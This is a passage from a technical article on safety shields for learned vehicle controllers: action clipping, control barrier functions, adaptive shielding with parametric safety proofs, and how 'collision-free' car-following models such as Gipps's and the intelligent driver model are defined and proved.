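Some networks choose from a short list of actions and give each one a probability or a score. The shield can remove the forbidden actions and take the highest-ranked one that remains. Suppose a network can accelerate at 3 m/s², hold its speed or brake at 5 m/s², and assigns these actions probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. At a gap of 85 metres, accelerating is forbidden because it requires a gap of 101.3 metres, but holding speed is allowed because it requires 80.9. The car therefore holds its speed, whereas a shield that switched to the fallback would brake.

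Fulton and Platzer (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, apply such a restriction from the start of learning, in a method they call Justified Speculative Control. They first verify a control envelope in KeYmaera X and derive runtime checks from the proof. The agent then experiments only with actions that pass these checks. Fulton and Platzer prove that the safety result carries over to the learning agent as long as the world behaves as the model assumes. They also report that, in a simple model of adaptive cruise control, the agent keeps the performance benefits of reinforcement learning. If an observation contradicts the model, the agent stops optimizing for efficiency and tries to learn a way back to states that the model covers, but the theorem does not guarantee safety during that return.

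De Cooman and Suykens use a list of manoeuvres, called options, which may each last several time steps. One option raises the speed in steps of 2 m/s, and another moves the car to the next lane in about five seconds. An option is available only if its target speed and position lie within the current safety bounds, and the network selects the available option with the highest estimated value. The shield checks each option as if the ego car were already at its target and everything else were unchanged. For a lane change, this poorly predicts the traffic five seconds later, so the shield repeats the check at every time step and aborts the manoeuvre if the check fails.

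The quality of the result depends on the network's ranking, which may be unreliable below the top choice because training without a shield does little to correct the ranking of actions the network seldom takes. A short list of actions also makes corrections coarse. At a gap of 80 metres, holding speed is only just forbidden, and the only action left is braking at 5 m/s², although braking at 0.15 m/s² would be enough.

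### The smallest change that keeps a barrier intact

For continuous outputs, many control engineers use a control barrier function. This is a function H of the state that is zero or positive in the states the car may occupy and negative outside them. Suppose the state s changes at the rate f(s) + k(s)a, where f describes how it moves by itself and k how the action a affects it. H is a control barrier function if, in every state with H(s) ≥ 0, at least one available action satisfies

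∇H(s) · (f(s) + k(s)a) ≥ −κ(H(s)).

The left-hand side is the rate at which H changes under the action a. The function κ is strictly increasing and κ(0) = 0. At the edge of the permitted region, H is zero, so under the inequality H cannot fall further and the state cannot cross the edge. Well inside the region, H may fall, but the maximum rate of fall decreases as H nears zero. If κ(H) = H, for example, a state with H = 10 may lose at most 10 units per second and a state with H = 1 at most 1. If the inequality holds at every moment, the permitted region is an invariant.

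The shield takes the allowed action closest to the proposal. It minimises (a − proposal)² subject to the inequality and the car's physical limits. This is a quadratic program, which has a quadratic objective and linear constraints, and standard software solves small ones in milliseconds.

An application to car-following appears in Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Platoon-Centric Green Light Optimal Speed Advisory Using Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They train automated cars to save energy while travelling with human drivers through a series of traffic lights. In their settings, the barrier for the car ahead is

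H = g − 1.8v − 2 − (v − u)²/8.

H is the gap minus the sum of a 1.8-second headway, a standstill distance of 2 metres and the distance the ego car closes while braking at 4 m/s² to the lead car's speed. The last term applies only when the ego car is faster. If the ego car is travelling at 15 m/s, 40 metres behind a car travelling at 10 m/s, H is 7.9 metres. Yang and colleagues set κ(H) = H, and their inequality then limits the acceleration to 0.94 m/s², so the shield reduces a proposed acceleration of 2 m/s² to that limit.

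However, their inequality omits the term for the leader's acceleration that comes from differentiating H, so it is exact only when the leader's speed is constant. If the leader in this example is braking at 4 m/s², the correct limit is −0.70, so the ego car should brake, but the published condition still allows it to speed up. A worst-case version would use the leader's hardest braking for this term, much as the model of Prebet and colleagues does.

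A second gap is that the inequality must hold at every moment, but the controller runs only at intervals. An acceleration that satisfies it now may violate it a tenth of a second later. The car-following threshold avoids this problem because it already allows for a whole cycle, but a barrier function needs an extra margin. *EnergyShield* (Odema, Ferlez and colleagues, 2023) proves that such a margin exists for one steering shield. The shield treats the obstacle as slightly closer than it is, and turns the wheels as far as they will go if the car has entered the margin. The system needs this margin because the car sends the network's computations to a nearby computer to save energy, and keeps its last command while it waits for an answer. A monitor calculates how long the car can safely do so.

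### Outputs that depend on each other

When a controller has one output and its safe values form a single interval, clipping makes the smallest change, so a quadratic program is unnecessary. The two methods differ when a controller has several outputs and the safe values of one depend on the value of another.

A shield that clips each output separately can accept an unsafe combination. Braking and cornering, for example, both use the tyres' grip. When a rear tyre is at its limit, the squares of its lengthwise and sideways forces add up to the square of the available grip. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter* (Zhou, Zarrouki and colleagues, 2025) uses this relation in its model of a drifting car. If the tyres can supply 8 m/s² in total, the safe combinations of braking and cornering form a disc with a radius of 8 m/s². Clipping each output separately to 8 m/s² would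 allow 6 m/s² of each, although together they require about 8.5 m/s².

The designer could fit a box inside the disc by limiting each output to 5.6 m/s². Every combination in this box is safe, but the car can no longer brake at 8 m/s² on a straight road, where it needs no grip for cornering. If the shield instead makes the smallest change that brings a request into the disc, it reduces a request for 6 m/s² on both outputs to just under 5.7 m/s² on each, and still allows full braking on a straight road. A quadratic program can approximate this change if the designer replaces the disc with a polygon inside it, since the sides of a polygon are linear constraints.

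*Shield Synthesis for Real*, by Wu, Wang and colleagues, describes a related failure in shields that reason with true-or-false conditions. In its example, two outputs, x and y, are subject to three conditions: x + y ≤ 1.53, x < 1 and y < 1. A shield that treats the conditions as independent may decide to make the first true and the other two false. This is impossible, because if x and y are both at least 1, their sum is at least 2. The shield cannot rely on trying other combinations until one works, because it must answer within the same clock cycle and the number of attempts needed is not known in advance. Wu and colleagues therefore find the impossible combinations at design time and remove them from the game that generates the shield.

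### Barrier functions without online optimisation

A shield that solves an optimisation problem in every cycle depends on the solver finishing in time. *ShieldNN* (Ferlez, Elnaggar and colleagues, 2020) moves this work to the design stage. Its task is to keep a car at least a fixed distance from a stationary, disc-shaped obstacle by steering. The car follows the kinematic bicycle model, which treats the front wheels as one wheel and the rear wheels as another.

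The barrier depends on the distance to the obstacle and on the car's orientation. In the experiments, the safety radius is 4 metres. The car must stay at least 4 metres from the obstacle's centre when it points directly away, about 4.7 metres when it drives past at a tangent, and 7.7 metres when it points straight at the obstacle. The barrier does not depend on speed, so the shield can correct only the steering and leaves the throttle to the network.

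Ferlez and colleagues prove that, at a given orientation, any steering angle allowed at the edge of the permitted region is also allowed farther out. The shield can therefore use the limits at the edge for every distance, so they depend only on the orientation. A verification program checks that, for the chosen car and radius, there is an interval of allowed steering angles at every orientation. The shield then clips the network's steering angle to the interval for the current orientation.

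The lower limit is a concave curve, shaped like an arch, and the upper limit is its mirror image. Ferlez and colleagues approximate the curve with tangent lines. These lines never lie below the curve, so the approximate lower limit is never too low, and any error only makes the shield stricter. A small neural network represents the straight pieces exactly. At runtime, the shield evaluates this network and takes one maximum and one minimum.

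The limits are quick to compute because they come from the edge of the permitted region, but this also makes them stricter than necessary when the obstacle is far away. The proof covers one stationary obstacle and has no condition for the side of the road, an omission that mattered in the experiments described below.

### Why some action must always be allowed

All of these rules work only if at least one action is allowed. The theorem behind ShieldNN requires the set of allowed actions to be non-empty in every permitted state, and the verification program checks this. In the car-following theorem, braking at b is always allowed.

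A set can become empty when a designer combines limits that are individually safe. Suppose the ego car is travelling at 30 m/s, with a leader 60 metres ahead, as before, and a follower 30 metres behind travelling at 35 m/s. With the top speed and accelerations from the follower example in the previous section, the condition for the car behind requires the ego car to accelerate at 0.35 m/s² or more. The condition for the car ahead requires it to brake at more than 3.4 m/s², so no acceleration satisfies both.

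The clipping formula raises no error when the lower limit exceeds the upper one. With a lower limit of 0.35 and an upper limit of −3.4, min(max(a, lower), upper) returns −3.4 for every proposal a, while max(min(a, upper), lower) returns 0.35. The order of the two operations then determines which of the two cars the shield protects, so the program should check for crossed limits before it clips.

When a quadratic program has no solution, the solver can at least detect this. Yang and colleagues address a similar conflict at traffic lights, where a car may need to speed up to cross on green but the car ahead is in the way. They solve one program for crossing during the current green phase and another for waiting until the next, then use the solution that changes the controller's proposed action less. If only one program has a solution, the car can use that one, but the method doesn't help if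 neither does.

De Cooman and Suykens guarantee that an action is always available by adding an emergency option, which slows the car as quickly as the bounds permit and keeps its position in the lane. This option can start in any state. If the state is already unsafe, clipping moves the car towards the nearest safe region, but the emergency option is then only the best available attempt and does not guarantee safety.

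### Needless and jerky corrections

Lead cars seldom brake as hard as they can, so most interventions turn out to have been unnecessary. When the shield cuts acceleration from 2 to 0.62 m/s², passengers usually notice only that the car closes the gap slowly.

A shield can reduce a controller's performance, as an adaptive cruise control task from Anderson and colleagues shows. The controller must follow a leader as closely as possible without hitting it. They compare a shield that stays fixed throughout training with one that they improve as the network learns. In the trajectories they plot, the controller with the fixed shield is the first to slow down. The one with the improved shield closes the gap faster and slows down later, also without crashing. In another task, a point must go around a forbidden square. Its path bends clearly where the fixed shield takes over, but is smooth under the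 improved shield.

Abrupt changes are a problem even when the corrected value is allowed. In an example from Wu and colleagues, the error in an engine's air-fuel ratio must stay between −0.2 and 0.2. If the controller breaks the limit, a general-purpose solver may return any value in that interval, such as −0.19, even if the neighbouring values are quite different. That value satisfies the safety condition, but a real engine needs a stable signal. Their shield therefore predicts the next value from recent ones and uses the prediction if it is allowed. Otherwise, the shield calls the solver, which looks for an allowed value that also scores well on a measure of robustness.

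Zhou and colleagues include smoothness in the shield's optimisation. Their network chooses the curvature of the path that a drifting car should follow. The shield plans the curvature several steps ahead. It penalises any difference between its first curvature and the network's, and large changes in curvature from one step to the next. Planning ahead lets the shield begin a correction early and spread it out, but it must solve a larger problem in every cycle.

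### What a network learns behind a shield

A shield is useful during training because a learning program explores by trying actions with unknown results, and on a real road some of these would be fatal. Anderson and colleagues counted safety violations during training for two standard learning methods without a shield. One of them, constrained policy optimisation, is designed to stay within safety limits. Each method violated the safety condition in eight of ten tasks. In adaptive cruise control, the constrained method averaged 673 violations per training run and the other averaged 4.

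A shield can also speed up learning, because an episode that ends in a crash after a few seconds gives the agent little driving experience. Ferlez and colleagues tested this in CARLA, a driving simulator, on a curved road with stationary pedestrians as obstacles. They trained one agent without obstacles, one with obstacles but no shield, and one with both, for 6,000 episodes each (elsewhere the paper gives 60,000). The shielded agent collected 28% more reward than the unshielded agent trained with obstacles. It hit an obstacle only three times during training, and Ferlez and colleagues attribute these collisions to differences between the bicycle model and the simulated car.

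They then tested each agent over 200 episodes with the shield removed. In a second test, also without the shield, they shifted the obstacles at random from their usual places.

| Training | Episodes with an obstacle hit | Same, with shifted obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| No obstacles, no shield | 99.5% | 79.5% |
| Obstacles, no shield | 8.5% | 34% |
| Obstacles and shield | 44% | 60% |

With the shield switched off, the agent that had trained behind it hit obstacles about five times as often as the agent that had trained without it. The shielded agent had still learned something about avoiding obstacles, since it did much better than the agent that had trained without any, and its reward included a term for keeping its distance. But the shield had corrected its dangerous steering during training, so it had hardly ever collided and received the penalty. With the shield switched on, none of the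 three agents hit an obstacle in more than 0.5% of episodes.

Another side effect was that the shielded agent hit the kerb more often, in 30% of episodes by the end of training compared with 8% for the unshielded agent. Ferlez and colleagues explain that the shield steers the car away from obstacles and so towards the edge of the road, which it does not take into account. These results come from one agent of each kind, and training runs with different random seeds can vary a lot, so the exact ratios deserve little weight. The gap between 8.5% and 44% is still large, and it is in the expected direction.

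The clipping example shows why. At the gap of 85 metres, the shield turns outputs of 2 m/s² and 3 m/s² into the same 0.62 m/s². The car moves in the same way and the network receives the same reward, so the network gets no sign that 3 was the worse proposal or that either was wrong. Anderson and colleagues make the same point mathematically for fallback replacement. While the fallback acts, the car's behaviour does not depend on the network, so the learner gains no useful information. Their bound on the performance lost in learning contains a term proportional to the probability that the shield intervenes, and longer training alone does not make this term smaller.

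One remedy is to penalise corrections. Yang and colleagues subtract the square of the difference between the proposed and the corrected acceleration from the reward. Before weighting, the penalty is 1.9 for the output of 2 and 5.7 for the output of 3, so the network loses less reward as its output moves closer to the allowed range. They also make the quadratic program differentiable, which lets the training algorithm calculate how a change in the network's output would change the corrected action. For a single clipped acceleration, this adds little, because the corrected action stays at the limit as long as the proposal is above it. The calculated effect is then zero, and the training signal to lower the proposal has to come from the penalty.

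When the shield removes forbidden actions from a list, the learning rule must change too. Methods such as Q-learning estimate an action's value partly from the best action available in the next state. If this estimate includes actions that the shield will forbid, the network learns to head for states that look good only because of those actions. De Cooman and Suykens therefore adopt a method from Kalweit and co-workers, who showed that the learned behaviour is not the best available unless the estimate also excludes forbidden actions.

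Anderson and colleagues improve the shield along with the network. They begin with a simple verified controller and train a network to imitate it. They then improve the network through ordinary learning while the shield remains in place. Next, they search for a new verified controller that behaves as much like the improved network as possible, and repeat the cycle with this controller as the shield. The verified controllers consist of linear pieces, so the verifier never has to analyse a network. The updated shield led to better performance than a fixed one in four of the ten tasks, with a very large difference in two of them.

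In most of the tasks, updating the shield took the bulk of the training time, in one case more than seven hours. Adaptive cruise control was an exception because its safety condition is simple to verify. Its shield took less than a minute and its network about 18 minutes.

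## Bounding the parameters of a controller instead of its actions

The shields described so far check an acceleration in every cycle. A designer can instead have the network set only the parameters of a fixed control law, such as the time gap to the leader or the maximum acceleration. The intelligent driver model, a widely used car-following model covered in the next section, has both of these parameters. The shield clips each parameter to its verified range, and the law then computes the acceleration from the gap and the two speeds.

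In this design, the control law keeps reacting to the leader whatever the network does. It brakes when the leader brakes, even if the network has output the same time gap for the last minute. The designer can therefore work out the verified range once, as a fixed interval, whereas the only safe fixed limit on acceleration made the car brake constantly. The network can also run less often than the control law.

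The drawback is that the safety proof must now cover the control law as well. Prebet and colleagues had this problem with the simulator for their case study. In its default configuration, the network raises or lowers a reference speed in steps of 5 m/s, and a fixed low-level controller brings the car to that speed. If the car is travelling at 10 m/s and the reference speed is 20 m/s, the action called "brake" lowers the reference to 15 m/s, and the car accelerates. Their theorem assumes braking slows the car, so it does not apply to this configuration. They trained a new network that sets the acceleration directly.

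### Every constant value is safe, but changing the value is not

Consider the rule "keep 2 metres plus τ times your speed", where τ is the time gap in seconds. A simple law that follows it is

a = (u − v)/τ.

The gap changes at the rate u − v. Under this law, τv changes at the rate τa, which is also u − v. So g − τv stays constant, and a car that starts with a gap of 2 + τv metres keeps a gap of 2 + τv metres as its speed v changes. Its speed is never negative, so the gap never falls below 2 metres.

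To keep the arithmetic short, suppose that the law acts continuously and that both cars can brake at 5 m/s² and no harder (b = B = 5). The proof for a given τ then uses the invariant

g ≥ 2 + τv and v − u ≤ bτ.

The second part ensures that the law never requires more braking than the car has. Let start(τ) stand for this condition and drive(τ) for a stretch of driving with time gap τ. A designer might prove any of three claims about the range from 1 to 2 seconds:

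- The law is safe for one value: `start(1) → [drive(1)*] g > 0`.
- The law is safe for every constant value: `start(τ) → [drive(τ)*] g > 0` for each τ from 1 to 2.
- The law is safe while the value changes: `start(τ) → [(τ := * ; ?(1 ≤ τ ≤ 2) ; drive(τ))*] g > 0`.

A shield that clips a network's output needs the last claim, because the network may output a new τ at any time. In that formula, τ is chosen inside the loop, so each pass can use a different value. The argument above proves safety for every constant τ, but clipping a changing τ to the range from 1 to 2 is not enough to guarantee safety.

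Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s with a gap of 32 metres, exactly what the rule requires for τ = 1. The network then outputs τ = 2, which is within the range and looks more cautious. The rule for τ = 2 requires 62 metres, so the invariant is false and the proof no longer applies.

This can end in a crash. With τ = 2, the law responds half as strongly to a difference in speed, and the gap shrinks by 2 metres for every metre per second that the ego car loses. If the leader brakes to a standstill at 5 m/s², the ego car needs a 60-metre gap to slow from 30 m/s to a stop, but it has only 32 metres. After about five seconds, the ego car is travelling at 14 m/s when it hits the leader, which is still moving at almost 5 m/s. If τ had stayed at 1, the ego car would have stopped 2 metres behind the leader.

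A larger gap at the start would not solve the problem. Suppose the network outputs τ = 2 whenever the traffic slows and τ = 1 whenever it speeds up. Slowing from 30 to 20 m/s shrinks the gap by 20 metres, and returning to 30 m/s widens it by only 10. A car that starts with the full 62 metres crashes during the sixth slowdown, although either value of τ would have been safe if held constant.

Practical laws usually add a term that brakes the car when its gap is too short. With such a term, the car might well avoid a collision after the switch from 1 to 2. But the proof for constant values still would not show this, because its invariant is false from the switch until the gap is long enough again. If the leader holds 30 m/s and the ego car brakes at 5 m/s², the gap takes two seconds to recover.

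### A common invariant or a guard on switching

One remedy is to use an invariant that does not mention τ. The designer proves that one pass through the loop preserves it for any τ in the range. The next pass can then start from the same invariant with a different τ, so the proof by induction still works.

The braking condition g > v²/(2b) − u²/(2B) is a natural candidate for the common invariant. At 30 m/s with a gap of 32 metres, it holds with 32 metres to spare, both before and after the switch to τ = 2. The law must also preserve the condition, but the simple law above cannot preserve any common invariant, because the sequence of slowdowns leads to a crash from any starting gap. The designer has to change the law, for example by capping its acceleration at the limit derived earlier for the current state. The cap makes every value of τ safe, even those outside the range, so τ affects only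 comfort and traffic flow, and clipping it adds nothing to safety. Clipping matters for laws that preserve the common invariant for some parameter values but not for others.

The other remedy keeps the invariant that depends on τ and puts a guard on switching. The shield accepts a new value τ′ only if the current state already satisfies the invariant for τ′. Otherwise it keeps the old value, which is always allowed. At a speed v of 30 m/s and a gap g of 32 metres, the largest acceptable value is (g − 2)/v = 1, so the shield rejects the switch to 2.

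The car can prepare for the switch by braking slightly more than the law requires, which never violates the invariant for τ = 1. If it brakes at 1 m/s² behind a leader that holds 30 m/s, after six seconds it is travelling at 24 m/s with a gap of 50 metres. This is exactly the gap required for τ = 2 at that speed, so the shield can accept the new value.

Lowering τ needs a check too. A shorter time gap requires less distance, so the first part of the invariant still holds. But a car with τ = 2 is nearly 10 m/s faster than a leader that has been braking at 5 m/s² for several seconds. If τ drops to 1 at that moment, the law requires braking at almost 10 m/s², twice what the car can do. The second part of the invariant, v − u ≤ bτ′, prevents this change.

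With a guard, the verified range again depends on the state, so the shield must recompute it whenever the network proposes a change. This makes the design somewhat more complicated.

### Parameters that describe the world

The controller chooses the time gap τ, so the shield can set it directly. Braking power, road slope and sensor delay are physical quantities, and clipping an estimate of one does not change its true value. Suppose a network estimates from camera images that the car can brake at 7 m/s², and the shield clips this to 6 m/s², the top of a plausible range. If the road is wet and the brakes deliver only 4 m/s², the car needs 112.5 metres to stop from 30 m/s, but the shield's calculation allows only 75.

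A proof can assume only bounds on quantities such as reaction time and braking. Prebet and colleagues let both vary during the drive, as long as each stays within its bounds. Their theorem covers these changes because they occur inside the loop and the invariant relies only on the guaranteed braking b.

The bound b must hold for the whole trip. For the earlier car at 30 m/s behind a leader at 25 m/s that can brake at 8 m/s², the braking condition requires a gap of 50.9 metres with b = 5 and 73.4 metres with b = 4. If the gap is 60 metres when rain reduces the car's braking from 5 to 4 m/s², the car leaves the invariant, as it did when τ rose from 1 to 2, but this time no guard can block the change. The designer can choose a b low enough for the worst road the car will meet, but the car then keeps needlessly long gaps on every other road.

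### A proof with unknown parameters

Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, show how to start with cautious bounds and tighten them during operation. They build on Fulton and Platzer's Justified Speculative Control, described above, and also prove their models in differential dynamic logic.

The first example is a train that must stop before a fixed point on the track. When the controller commands an acceleration c, the train's actual acceleration is θc + φ, where θ and φ are unknown and the shield has only bounds on them. If full braking is a command of −5 m/s², θ is at least 0.8 and φ is at most 0.5, then the train brakes at no less than 0.8 × 5 − 0.5 = 3.5 m/s² and needs at most 129 metres to stop from 30 m/s. If measurements later show that θ is at least 0.95 and φ is at most 0.1, the guaranteed braking rises to 4.65 m/s² and the maximum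 stopping distance falls to 97 metres.

As in the car-following theorem, the bounds appear in the proof as symbols, so one proof covers all bounds and all values of θ and φ that satisfy them. At runtime the shield only inserts the latest numbers into its test.

The bounds change while the train is moving, which raises the same problem as a change of τ. Feng and colleagues solve it by requiring the invariant to be monotone, so that tightening a bound never makes a safe state unsafe. Here a tighter bound means stronger guaranteed braking and a shorter stopping distance, so a train that had enough room before the update still has enough after it. The shield replaces a bound only when the new value is tighter, so it needs no guard.

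The unknown may also vary along the track. In a second example, a slope adds an unknown acceleration f(x) at position x. The designer assumes that f never exceeds a known maximum F and changes by at most k per metre. A bound on f at one position then also bounds f further ahead, but loosens by k for every metre between the two positions.

Suppose, as in one of the case studies, that the brakes deliver 4 m/s² on level track, F is 2.5 m/s² and k is 0.002. If only the maximum F is known, the guaranteed deceleration is 1.5 m/s², and the train needs 300 metres to stop from 30 m/s. If f is also known to be at most 0.5 at the train's current position, it can rise to at most 0.5 + 0.002 × 300 = 1.1 within the next 300 metres. The brakes then deliver at least 2.9 m/s², so the train can stop within about 155 metres.

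### Estimates that may be wrong, and a budget for errors

Sensors are noisy, so a bound from measurements may be false. Feng and colleagues attach an error probability ε to each one. If the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, a single reading gives the bound

reading + k × (distance travelled since the reading) + σz,

where z depends on ε. For an ε of one in ten million, z is about 5.2. With σ = 1 m/s², one reading would add 5.2 m/s² for noise alone, which is useless when F is 2.5. Averaging n readings divides the noise term by the square root of n, so 20 readings bring it down to about 1.2.

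But older readings come from farther back. At 30 m/s and one reading per second, the last 20 readings were taken an average of 285 metres behind the train. On a track with k = 0.002, that distance adds 0.57 m/s² to the bound. A train with a precise sensor on an irregular track should therefore use its readings right away, while one with a noisy sensor on a smooth track should collect many before using them.

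The designer sets a safety budget, the total probability of failure allowed for the system. Each estimate uses up its own ε, the allowed probability that its bound is false, and the shield skips any estimate whose ε exceeds the remaining budget. The probability that at least one bound is false is at most the sum of these ε values, so it never exceeds the budget. When the budget runs out, the bounds stay fixed, and the train remains as safe as before but stops learning.

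A second learned component decides when to make an estimate, how much of the budget to spend and how to weight the readings. Safety does not depend on what this component decides, as long as it decides without seeing the values of the readings. If it could take 20 readings and keep only the most favourable, the error probabilities would be meaningless. The shield also must not reuse a reading in a later cycle, because earlier readings may have influenced where the train is now.

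Under the main theorem, a system that starts inside the invariant with correct initial bounds stays safe forever with probability at least one minus the budget. The theorem assumes that the model covers every motion the real system can make, that the noise has the stated distribution, and that the bound on how fast f can change is correct. None of the case studies concerns car-following, but a car could estimate its braking power in the same way, since a higher b only shortens the required gap. A patch of ice would violate the assumption of gradual change, so the theorem would no longer apply.

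### Four case studies

Feng and colleagues tested the method in simulation against an agent with no shield and an agent with a fixed shield that never tightens its bounds. All three agents received the same estimates as inputs, so they differed only in whether a shield also used those estimates. In the "Sisyphean" train case, a train on one fixed hill must stop at a station. The "versatile" train runs on a new track in every episode. A robot must cross a river at night by a bridge whose position it does not know, using a lamp that reveals the bridge only at close range. An aircraft must avoid an intruder that may or may not follow the rules of ACAS X, a collision avoidance system.

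The table shows the average return (total reward) after training and the average number of crashes during training without a shield, over three runs each.

| Case | Return, no shield | Return, fixed shield | Return, adaptive shield | Training crashes, no shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sisyphean train | 8.3 | 5.5 | 7.0 | 111 |
| Versatile train, irregular track, precise sensor | 10.0 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 103 |
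| Versatile train, smooth track, noisy sensor | 9.5 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 94 |
| River crossing | 3.9 | −5.0 | 4.2 | 326 |
| Aircraft | 6.7 | 4.5 | 6.6 | 987 |

Neither kind of shielded agent crashed during or after training. The fixed shield reduced the return on both trains, and the adaptive shield recovered about half of that loss on the Sisyphean train and most of it on the versatile train. In the river case, the agent with the fixed shield never crossed, because the shield's estimate of the bridge's location never became certain enough. The agent with the adaptive shield learned to approach the river, switch on the lamp and walk along the bank until it found the bridge.

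The aircraft case shows how a budget works with yes-or-no evidence. The aircraft receives two independent signs of whether the intruder follows the rules, and each wrongly indicates compliance with a probability of one in ten thousand. One sign is not enough, because the budget is one in ten million per episode. The probability that both are wrong is one in a hundred million, which is within the budget, so the aircraft can make a smaller avoidance manoeuvre when both indicate compliance.

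Results for the versatile train confirmed that the best use of readings depends on the track. A fixed rule that used them at every step scored 9.6 on the irregular track and 6.4 on the smooth one. A rule that waited 20 steps scored 8.5 and 8.7, respectively, and the learned component scored 9.1 on both tracks.

These experiments ran for thousands of episodes, far too few to confirm a failure rate of one in ten million. That figure rests on the proof, whose assumptions the simulated worlds satisfied by design. Feng and colleagues show in an appendix that larger budgets did lead to crashes. With a budget of one in ten per episode on the smooth track, the versatile train crashed 124 times on average during training. The theorem would have allowed at least 400 crashes, since training lasted at least 4,000 episodes. With a budget of one in a hundred thousand or less, there were no crashes.

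The shield added at most 15% to the training time. Covering all the cases required proving 32 formulas, of which 27 needed little or no human help. An experienced KeYmaera X user can prove each of the other five in under an hour.

### When the safety requirement changes

In most of these cases, the requirement was fixed and the uncertainty was about the environment. Corsi and colleagues study a requirement that changes during operation. Their robot moves among stationary obstacles and sees only a small square around itself, so the set of places it must avoid changes with every step.

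Corsi and colleagues compute shields in advance because computing a new one at each step is slow. Each shield covers an obstacle in a single cell of the robot's visible square. When the robot sees obstacles in several cells, it keeps only the actions that the shields for all those cells allow. On their coarsest grid, which has 400 cells, this requires 400 shields. Preparing one for every possible arrangement of obstacles would require 2⁴⁰⁰, which is infeasible.

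This intersection can leave a state with no allowed action. The shield for one obstacle may allow only a left turn and the shield for another only a right turn, just as the limits for a leader and a follower can conflict. The algorithm deletes such states, then deletes every action that could lead to them, and repeats this until each remaining state has an allowed action. This search is faster than starting from scratch because the separate shields have already ruled out most unsafe actions.

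The robot also has to switch safely from one shield to the next, although an obstacle may come into view at any step. Corsi and colleagues treat everything beyond the visible square as unsafe, so each shield can keep the robot safe inside its own square forever. The robot adopts a new shield only if that shield covers its current state, and otherwise keeps the old one. This is the same guard as for τ, applied to a whole shield instead of a number. Corsi and colleagues prove that the robot always has a safe action under this rule, provided that the obstacles do not move. A moving car could enter the area that the old shield still counts as free.

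Preparing the shields took 3 to 19 minutes on a personal computer, depending on the grid. In 70 random navigation problems per grid, adapting the shield took from a fraction of a second to a few seconds per step on average, up to five times faster than recomputing it. The control cycle in their model is 0.1 seconds, so an adaptation that takes seconds is too slow for a moving robot. The robot also sometimes got stuck, which Corsi and colleagues describe as a known problem with shields.

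## What collision-free means for each car-following model

Engineers who let a neural network set the parameters of a car-following model need to know what the model guarantees. Traffic researchers call several of these models "collision-free" or "accident-free", but the terms don't always mean the same thing. For some models, they only describe the designer's aim. Others have a handwritten proof, and a few have a proof checked by computer. The proofs also make different assumptions about brakes, delays and other drivers, and a real car that follows a "collision-free" model can still crash if those assumptions don't hold.

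### Gipps's safe speed

Gipps (1981), in *A Behavioural Car-Following Model for Computer Simulation*, wanted to predict how changes to a road affect its traffic. He needed a rule that has parameters corresponding to visible traits of drivers and cars, and that still works when the simulator updates each car only once per reaction time. In his model, each driver chooses a speed from which the car can stop safely even if the leader brakes to a standstill.

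Let T be the reaction time, b the hardest braking the driver wishes to use, and B the hardest braking the driver expects from the leader. The gap g here leaves out a small margin that the driver keeps even at rest. Suppose the leader starts braking now. The follower takes T seconds to go from its present speed v to its next speed w, continues at w for an extra delay θ, and then brakes at b. It stops in time if

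(v + w)T/2 + wθ + w²/(2b) ≤ g + u²/(2B).

With θ = 0, this gives the same limit on the speed at the end of a cycle as the shield derived earlier. Gipps sets θ to T/2, and solving for w gives

w ≤ −bT + √(b²T² + b(2g − vT + u²/B)).

A second limit reflects how cars accelerate towards their desired speed on an open road, and the car takes the lower of the two speeds. In the earlier example, a car travels at 30 m/s, 90 metres behind a leader at 25 m/s, with b = 5 m/s², B = 8 m/s² and T = 1 second. The shield would let it accelerate to almost 31.4 m/s, but Gipps's rule gives 29.1 m/s, so the car already brakes gently.

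Gipps introduced the extra delay as a margin for error. Without it, a simulated car would approach a stop line at full speed until it had to brake as hard as its driver was willing to brake. His safety proof also relies on the delay. In an appendix, he shows by hand that if the inequality holds now and the leader brakes no harder than B, the follower can satisfy it again T seconds later without braking harder than b. This is the induction step of an invariant proof.

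The extra delay matters in the last cycle before a standstill. A car at 1 m/s with b = 5 m/s² could stop within 10 centimetres. But the model spreads the stop over the whole one-second cycle, so the car covers 50 centimetres. The term wθ reserves exactly that distance.

B is the only quantity in the inequality that the driver cannot estimate by direct observation. If the driver's guess is too low, the proof no longer applies, and Gipps then assumes that the car can brake harder than its driver would like. A low guess also affects the traffic behind. Gipps simulated seven identical cars whose drivers were willing to brake at 3 m/s². A disturbance at the front faded as it travelled down the line when each driver expected the car ahead to brake at 3.5 m/s², but grew when each expected only 2.5 m/s².

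The proof compares stopping positions and doesn't require B to be at least b. In Gipps's main simulation, an average driver is willing to brake at 3.4 m/s² but expects the leader to brake at only 3.2 m/s². As shown earlier, two cars braking at these rates can in principle touch before reaching safe stopping positions. At ordinary speeds, the distance reserved for the extra delay is larger than this possible overlap.

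### Simplified and random versions

The textbook chapter *Car-Following Models based on Driving Strategies* simplifies Gipps's rule by using a single braking rate b for both cars. It describes the result as accident-free, but adds that if b is a comfortable rate, a follower may hit a leader that brakes harder than b. If b is instead the hardest possible braking, every stop in the simulation is an emergency stop.

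The chapter's typical values for a motorway are a braking deceleration b of 1 m/s², a reaction time of 1.1 seconds and a minimum gap of 3 metres. With these values, a car following at 30 m/s keeps a gap of 36 metres. If its leader brakes at 8 m/s² and stops after 56 metres, the follower has 92 metres to stop, but it would need 483 metres if it never braked harder than 1 m/s².

*Microscopic Modeling of Traffic Flow* (Krauß, 1998) studies "collision free vehicle dynamics" to understand congestion. The textbook chapter describes Krauß's model as essentially a stochastic version of Gipps's. The implementation in the traffic simulator Eclipse SUMO computes a safe speed and then applies a random imperfection called "dawdling", which makes a car drive more slowly than it could. This does not endanger the car itself, since driving below the safe speed is always allowed, but the car behind must be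 prepared for the sudden loss of speed.

In traffic simulation, the absence of collisions is mainly a convenience, because a simulated pile-up would disrupt a study of congestion, but it hinders the study of accidents. *A safety adapted car following model for traffic safety studies* criticises the assumption in simulators that all drivers behave safely, and modifies Gipps's model to produce the dangerously short headways found in recordings of real traffic. A controller's low crash rate among simulated Gipps drivers is therefore weak evidence that it will be safe among real drivers.

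### The intelligent driver model

Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing introduced the intelligent driver model in 2000. It gives the car's acceleration directly:

dv/dt = a_max · [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s*/g)²],

s* = s₀ + vτ + v(v − u)/(2√(a_max · b_com)).

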